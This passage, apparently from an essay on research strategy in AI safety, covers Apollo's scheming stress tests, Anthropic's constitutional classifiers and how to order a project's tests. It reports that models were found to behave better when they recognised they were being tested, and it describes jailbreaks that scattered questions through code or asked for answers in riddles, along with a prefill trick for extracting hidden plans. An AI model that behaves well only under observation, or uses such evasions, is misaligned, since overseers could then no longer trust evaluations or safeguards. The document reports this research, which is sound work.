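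In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study aimed more directly at training teams. They used controlled stress tests to look for early signs of scheming in frontier models, and studied whether it could be reduced by deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Covert misbehaviour fell significantly but didn't disappear. The main confounder was that the models had also become better at recognising the tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they thought they were being observed. A training team would need to know how much before relying on the method.

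By that update, Apollo had made evaluations its second priority. Tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do, so the team now mainly studies whether and how scheming will arise as training changes. Apollo also no longer listed an interpretability team, although at the end of 2024 it had wanted to expand that work and become a major centre for it outside the AI companies. Apollo doesn't explain this change in the update. An early interpretability project had mostly negative results, and Apollo thought it had moved to large models before it understood small ones, but this doesn't explain a decision made much later.

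Apollo also added a commercial route. In 2023 it was wary of selling audits or tools because the profit motive might conflict with safety. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, because it expected demand that a non-profit couldn't meet. It now sells a monitor for coding agents. This chain is shorter than one that depends on persuading a regulator, since a customer can install the product directly. To limit commercial pressure, Apollo reserved board seats for independent directors who may put the mission first.

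The assumption about regulators has been slower to come true. In May 2026 Apollo Research still described access before release as something several companies gave voluntarily. By September it was arguing on its blog for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, because some recent incidents began much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test.

### Constitutional classifiers, from a promise to a product

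When Anthropic began its work on jailbreaks, the company itself already needed the result. Its responsible scaling policy had already committed it to stronger protections once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the commitment also applies if the company can't yet show that a model is far enough below the threshold. Perez, a senior author on the paper by Sharma and colleagues, had cited such policies as a reason to work on jailbreaks.

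The researchers worked backward from the harm of a non-expert getting serious help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That person would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions, so the researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in an area.

Their defence uses two classifiers. One reads the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. If the threat changes, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

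They tested two versions, and the results are easy to mix up. For the prototype, they offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They estimated that 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total. No report submitted had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no deployment team could have used it.

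The researchers then widened the list of harmless topics, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. On an automated set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons, this improved version cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested only the prototype. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that someone did find a universal jailbreak in another bug bounty.

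Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed the stronger protections, but couldn't rule it out.

The first version's costs still made it less practical to deploy. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also found that attackers could get past it by scattering a question through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that look innocent without the question. The team then made the classifier read the question and answer together, which blocked many of these attacks but cost 50% more to run.

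To reduce compute, the researchers first screen exchanges with a probe that reads Claude's internal activity. The probe adds almost none, because Claude produces that activity anyway while answering. A separate classifier examines only the exchanges the probe flags, about 5.5% of traffic. The final system used 3.5% as much compute as the earlier generation. (The paper's larger claim, a 40-fold saving, is relative to the more compute-intensive intermediate design.) The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older system when the researchers remeasured it. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, people found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

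Few research projects start with a company that has promised to solve the problem and colleagues who can say which drawbacks would be acceptable in a solution. The researchers still had to make the defence work, but they already knew someone would want it.

### Why long chains are weak

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, showed in a comment on Nanda's longlist how much a longer chain can take for granted. He doubted that there was a good explanation of how auditing a finished model would help. If the audit finds the model safe, the company could have skipped the audit. If it finds that the model would kill everyone, the company holds the model back and somebody less careful builds another.

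Shah acknowledged that the audit could buy time by convincing other people of the danger. This works only if people start out uncertain about the risk, the tools produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time changes the outcome. He preferred to use interpretability during training, which helps if training would otherwise produce a deceptive model and the tools prevent that.

Another commenter replied that a company with a lead over its rivals would have time to fix a model that failed its audit, and that other companies might take the warning seriously. Shah agreed that this was plausible. A year later, he added that he had undersold audits, because companies may be less inclined to race against a rival they know to be careful. He had also pointed out that a chain's chance of success depends on how likely each link is to hold, as well as on the number of links. Three links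 that each hold with probability 0.9 give a 73% chance of success, while two links at 0.4 give 16%.

Here is an invented project with three links. A user would adopt the result (probability 0.3), the effect exists in a small model (0.5), and it also holds on a frontier model (0.8). If the links are independent, the chance that all three hold is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12.

The project fails about seven times in eight, even though none of these numbers looks hopeless. A second route to impact with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one works to about 23%, but only if the two routes are independent. They often depend on the same experiment, so both fail if the effect doesn't exist.

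### Which link to test first

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, advises people to reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then reach the hard part and find that he had to abandon the whole plan. But the hardest part can wait if it is a long calculation that will almost certainly work and a quick, untried step might show that the project will fail.

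Miranda (2026) teaches a simpler rule to Stanford students, which is to find the biggest uncertainty in a project and reduce it first. Steinhardt's version also takes into account how long each test takes. For a test that gives its answer only at the end, the researcher can divide the chance of failure by the number of days and start with the highest figure:

| Link | Chance it holds | Days to test | Chance of failure per day |
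|---|---|---|---|
| A user would adopt the result | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The effect exists | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| It holds on a frontier model | 0.8 | 20 | 0.01 |

The researcher always pays for the first test, but pays for each later one only if everything before it has held. In the order of the table, the expected time is

1 + (0.3 × 2) + (0.3 × 0.5 × 20) = 4.6 days.

In reverse order, it is

20 + (0.8 × 2) + (0.8 × 0.5 × 1) = 22 days.

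A project that passes every test takes 23 days in either order, so all the saving comes from giving up sooner on projects that would fail.

The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring tests, A and B, which take *t*ᴬ and *t*ᴮ days and succeed with probabilities *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ. Doing A first takes *t*ᴬ + *p*ᴬ*t*ᴮ days on average, and doing B first takes *t*ᴮ + *p*ᴮ*t*ᴬ, so A should come first when (1 − *p*ᴬ)/*t*ᴬ is larger than (1 − *p*ᴮ)/*t*ᴮ.

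The calculation assumes that the links are independent and that the researcher stops at the first failure. In practice, links often depend on each other. A user may want the result only if the effect is large, so the researcher should revise the estimated chance of adoption after seeing some data. Stopping makes sense only if the test has ruled out the idea. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment often rules out just one of many ways to carry out the idea, and he tries to find out why the experiment failed before moving on.

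The best order for tasks also depends on when failures become visible. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a 30-minute task has a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task has a 40% chance. The short task should come first if failures show up only at the end, but the long one should if they can show up at any moment. Under the first assumption, though, the two orders differ by only six minutes on average, so a choice this close isn't worth much thought.

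Researchers can often save more time by finding a quicker test. Like Perez, Steinhardt recommends de-risking, and he would de-risk every part of a project before carrying out any of it. In the invented project, a researcher might learn within an hour, by sending a few messages to a frontier model, that the effect is absent, before committing to the 20-day experiment.

The single day for checking with the user may be the least realistic number in the table. People can be politely encouraging about a hypothetical result and then ignore the real one. They can also be unimpressed by an idea they would like once they saw it. The researcher behind the lean startup advice once got a lukewarm response to a rough idea for a paper, wrote it anyway, and found that people were excited by the first draft. The same researcher also spent a day collecting reactions to OpenAI's GPT-2 from Twitter, and colleagues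 were so interested that the researcher changed the direction of their PhD.

Showing users something, even a mock-up of the final graph, is therefore better than asking whether they would be interested. In the invented project, an encouraging first conversation might raise the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.6, which still leaves plenty of doubt. After the two-day experiment, and before spending 20 days on the frontier model, the researcher could return with real data and ask what else the user would need.

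## Can the value of research be foreseen? Objections to planning ahead

Researchers can only test the steps of a theory of change that somebody has already thought of. When Nanda's team published its procedure in December 2025, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected that nobody could have written down such a theory in advance for the discoveries that mattered most.

### Newton without a theory of change

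In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, Ngo said he is sceptical of choosing work by its theory of change or by whether it will produce benefits within ten years, because he thinks important science often comes from open-ended curiosity. He gave a version of the claim that he called provocative, which is that researchers can almost never work out a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs before making them. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then trying to predict it before they had the theory.

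Ngo thinks attempts to forecast the value of research would fail and also do harm. Researchers who must justify a project by its impact will tend to drop questions whose importance nobody can explain yet.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, made a similar argument in a workshop talk, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when artisans had turned fine glass into spectacles. Galileo ground Venetian glass into a better telescope and showed the Senate ships hours before anyone could see them by eye. The senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found the moons of Jupiter.

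A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added some context to the post. So Galileo had no theory of change, but he did have an important question and an instrument that might answer it, which many curiosity-driven projects lack.

Famous discoveries are also a biased sample. People who argue for following curiosity rarely mention the years Newton spent on alchemy. To compare curiosity with planning, we would need to know how many people followed their curiosity and found nothing.

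### What the replies answer

Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so people who think they can succeed that way should generally prefer it. He gave AI control and monitoring a model's chain of thought as examples of incremental work that could prevent a catastrophe. Nanda agreed. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but he thinks incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that a massive change of paradigm might reduce it even more, or people might waste a lot of time looking for one.

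These replies answer Ngo's complaint that most of the field seems to have given up, since someone can reasonably work on reducing a risk without expecting to eliminate it. But they do not refute his claim about breakthroughs, because even if most progress is incremental, a few unplanned discoveries could account for much of its value. The DeepMind team concedes that he might be right about this, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They want some of the field to do it, but expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it most.

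In a later clarification, Ngo distinguished engineering, which tries to make models more aligned, from science, which might also reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wants more science, and he worries that engineering projects will become efforts to persuade people. His example was DeepMind's North Star of stopping models from acting differently in tests. Work toward it could help developers fix a misaligned model, but it could also turn into gathering evidence to convince politicians and company leaders.

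Ngo and Shah also disagree about whether the incremental work helps at all. Ngo is confused about whether RLHF, evaluations and almost all governance work are good, bad or roughly neutral. Shah replied that almost any action could backfire, including a donation to a malaria charity, and that the work substantially reduces risk on average. If Ngo's doubt is justified, a plausible theory of change may be wrong about whether a project helps or harms, as well as by how much.

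Wei Dai, an early LessWrong contributor, accepted Ngo's account of breakthroughs but asked whether curiosity had also created the problem. He suggested curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until money and power replaced it in the last few years, so he would hesitate to encourage more people to follow theirs, even in AI safety. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aside in the deep learning era to pursue scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past.

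Dai's reply shows that curiosity can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that planners would find the discoveries Ngo cares about. Dai thinks humans are very bad at reasoning about consequences, and he found it hard to name really good examples of it. Ngo took that as a reason to use strategies that require less of this reasoning. Dai still sees no good substitute, because rules and virtues that people refine through their mistakes work best when the world changes slowly.

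### Too many routes to the goal

Working backward is a kind of search that can be too large to carry out. If every outcome has three possible immediate causes, a researcher who works back four steps has 3⁴ = 81 chains to consider. With 30 possible causes at each step, there are 810,000.

Chess players face this problem. When few pieces are left, they can reason back from checkmate. At the start of a game there are too many possible checkmates to do this, so they look for advantages that would help them reach most of them, such as having more pieces than the opponent.

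A planner can also settle on one route too early. Before the Second World War, the Japanese navy planned to defeat the United States in a single decisive battle between fleets. Working backward could have been useful at a more general level. Japan wanted to stop Western powers from breaking up its empire, and its options were few enough to compare: diplomacy, deterrence, defence on land or control of the sea. The danger came from planning the last step in such detail. People who work forward can overlook alternatives too.

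In alignment, working backward is manageable when the goal is close. A company that wants to know whether its next model behaves differently when it is being tested has only a few ways to find out. Someone who starts from "AI goes well" has an enormous number of possible chains of steps to that goal and little evidence for choosing between them.

It helps to work from both ends. If a researcher has 30 options at each step in either direction, going two steps back from the goal and two steps forward from what is possible today gives 2 × 30² = 1,800 half-chains. The task is then to find two that meet. These numbers are only illustrative, but one reason to combine the two approaches is that it leaves fewer possibilities to search than working from one end.

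People can also fake a theory of change by starting with a project they already like, attaching a chain of reasons to it, and then defending the chain. This may be worse than having no plan, because researchers who follow their curiosity at least keep absorbing information that could change their minds.

### Two weeks of curiosity

Google DeepMind lets researchers follow their curiosity in what it calls exploratory projects. They start in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable under several theories of change. Examples include how reasoning models reach their answers and cases of deception by models in real use. The team excludes toy models and most model organisms, because these are so artificial that a researcher may end up studying quirks that won't generalise.

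One commenter disagreed about model organisms. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". The commenter expects this to stop working once models learn to recognise it, so researchers might learn more about future systems from a model organism trained to spot the trick than from an ordinary model. Nanda was happy to use a model organism for a narrow test like this, but doubted that exploring one freely would lead to useful discoveries.

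Once researchers have chosen a setting, they can follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, though it says slow or expensive experiments may need longer. Every few days the researchers should stop and ask what the big idea is. When the period ends, they look for a proxy task that would test their insight, preferably with help from someone outside the project. They can choose the task after seeing the data. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once. If they still can't find one, they should move on.

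The test should involve something other than interpretability's own concepts. If researchers think they have found a model's representation of being tested, they should check that changing it also changes what the model does, not just that it looks right.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin did a project of this kind under the team's supervision. They compared a reasoning model with its base model by measuring how much their predictions differed at each word. The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well, so they suspected that it could already backtrack but couldn't determine when to do so.

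To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They had not planned this test at the start, but it could have shown that their hypothesis was wrong.

The deadline would have been a problem for Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, whose work on Sonnet 4.5 also began with curiosity. A project led by Christina Lu started with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays when it talks to users. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This let them test whether holding the model at the Assistant end would make it harder to jailbreak without making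 it less capable.

With a two-week limit and one two-week extension, they would have had to stop after four weeks, perhaps before they found the direction. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had insisted on a proxy task from the start.

However, they don't recommend that most people work this way. Lindsey's five-person team is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, and it can read private training data. Almost anything it examines is new, so a month of exploring without a fixed goal is likely to turn up something. Its members are also unusually good at judging which odd results are worth pursuing. A newcomer studying a public model that hundreds of others have already examined has neither advantage. DeepMind often suggests that early-stage researchers set a tentative proxy task, explore it for a few days, and then change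 it if necessary.

### How well do people predict research results?

The best-known experimental evidence against pursuing goals directly comes from *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), which evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the experiment kept the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. The other ignored the exit and kept networks whose robots finished somewhere new. In a hard maze with tempting dead ends, selecting for closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting for novelty succeeded in 39.

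The robots that sought the exit got stuck because they had to move away from it before they could reach it, which made distance a bad measure of progress. DeepMind had a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, because lower approximation error didn't show whether they were becoming more useful. But the maze experiment isn't an argument against working backward in general, since someone with a map could trace the route back from the exit. The novelty search could also make thousands of failed attempts, and it did badly when the researchers opened up the maze so that robots could wander off indefinitely. Alignment researchers get far fewer attempts and have a much larger space to search.

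Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested more directly whether people can recognise a good research idea before anyone carries it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, they recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each of them an idea from either a human researcher or a language model. The experts each spent more than 100 hours on their project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. In an earlier study, reviewers had judged the language model's ideas more novel than the human ones. After execution, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

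This supports Perez's preference for a quick trial over a long discussion, because reviewers missed weaknesses that appeared once somebody did the work. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are much stronger than the one that wrote those ideas. The final scores were also reviewers' opinions of a paper, so a project could score well without making any AI system safer.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured results instead. They asked people and models which of two competing research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance, while a language model trained for the task and given a tool for finding related papers scored 64.4%. The trained model scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas and 77% on the full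 test set. Models not trained for the task, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance on the full set.

An alignment researcher who feels 80% sure that a method will work should take the experts' score seriously and run a quick test. But the study compared pairs of ideas that people had already thought worth trying, which are harder to tell apart than a good idea and a bad one. It also didn't cover whether anyone would use the resulting method, which is the part of a theory of change that is hardest to check in advance. A researcher may correctly predict that a new lie detector will beat an old one on a benchmark but be wrong about whether any company will use it.

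### When trying an idea becomes cheap

AI agents are making it easier to find out which ideas work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, coding agents used by the company's researchers completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

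A whole project is harder than one task. If a project needed five of the shorter tasks and success on each were independent, the agents would finish all five unaided only about 2% of the time. Their abilities are also uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Using agents mainly saves researchers time, not necessarily money. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

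That saving can change the order in which a researcher should test a theory of change. In the invented project with three links, the researcher started with the user (probability 0.3), then checked that the effect exists (0.5) and that it holds on a frontier model (0.8). Now suppose agents cut the two experiments from two and 20 days to half a day and five days, while talking to the user still takes a day. The small experiment now has the highest chance of failure per day and should come first. The expected time falls from 4.6 days to

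0.5 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.3 × 5) = 1.75 days.

In 20 working days, the researcher can now get through about 11 ideas instead of four, so Perez's advice to try things quickly becomes more attractive. But the researcher needs 11 ideas a month as good as the previous four, and has to find users willing to look at the five or six that survive the first experiment.

If the extra ideas are worse, many of the positive results will be false. Suppose a quick test detects 80% of real effects and wrongly reports an effect for 5% of the ideas that don't work. A researcher who tests 100 ideas, 10 of them good, will get about eight real successes and four or five false ones. With agents, the researcher might test 1,000 ideas, only 20 of them good, and get 16 real successes and 49 false ones, which someone would have to tell apart.

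In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. People still decided which ideas and results to pursue. Public agents let outside researchers run more experiments too, but everyone else can use the same agents. An obvious experiment on a public model is therefore less likely to have counterfactual impact than it was when Perez gave his advice in 2024.
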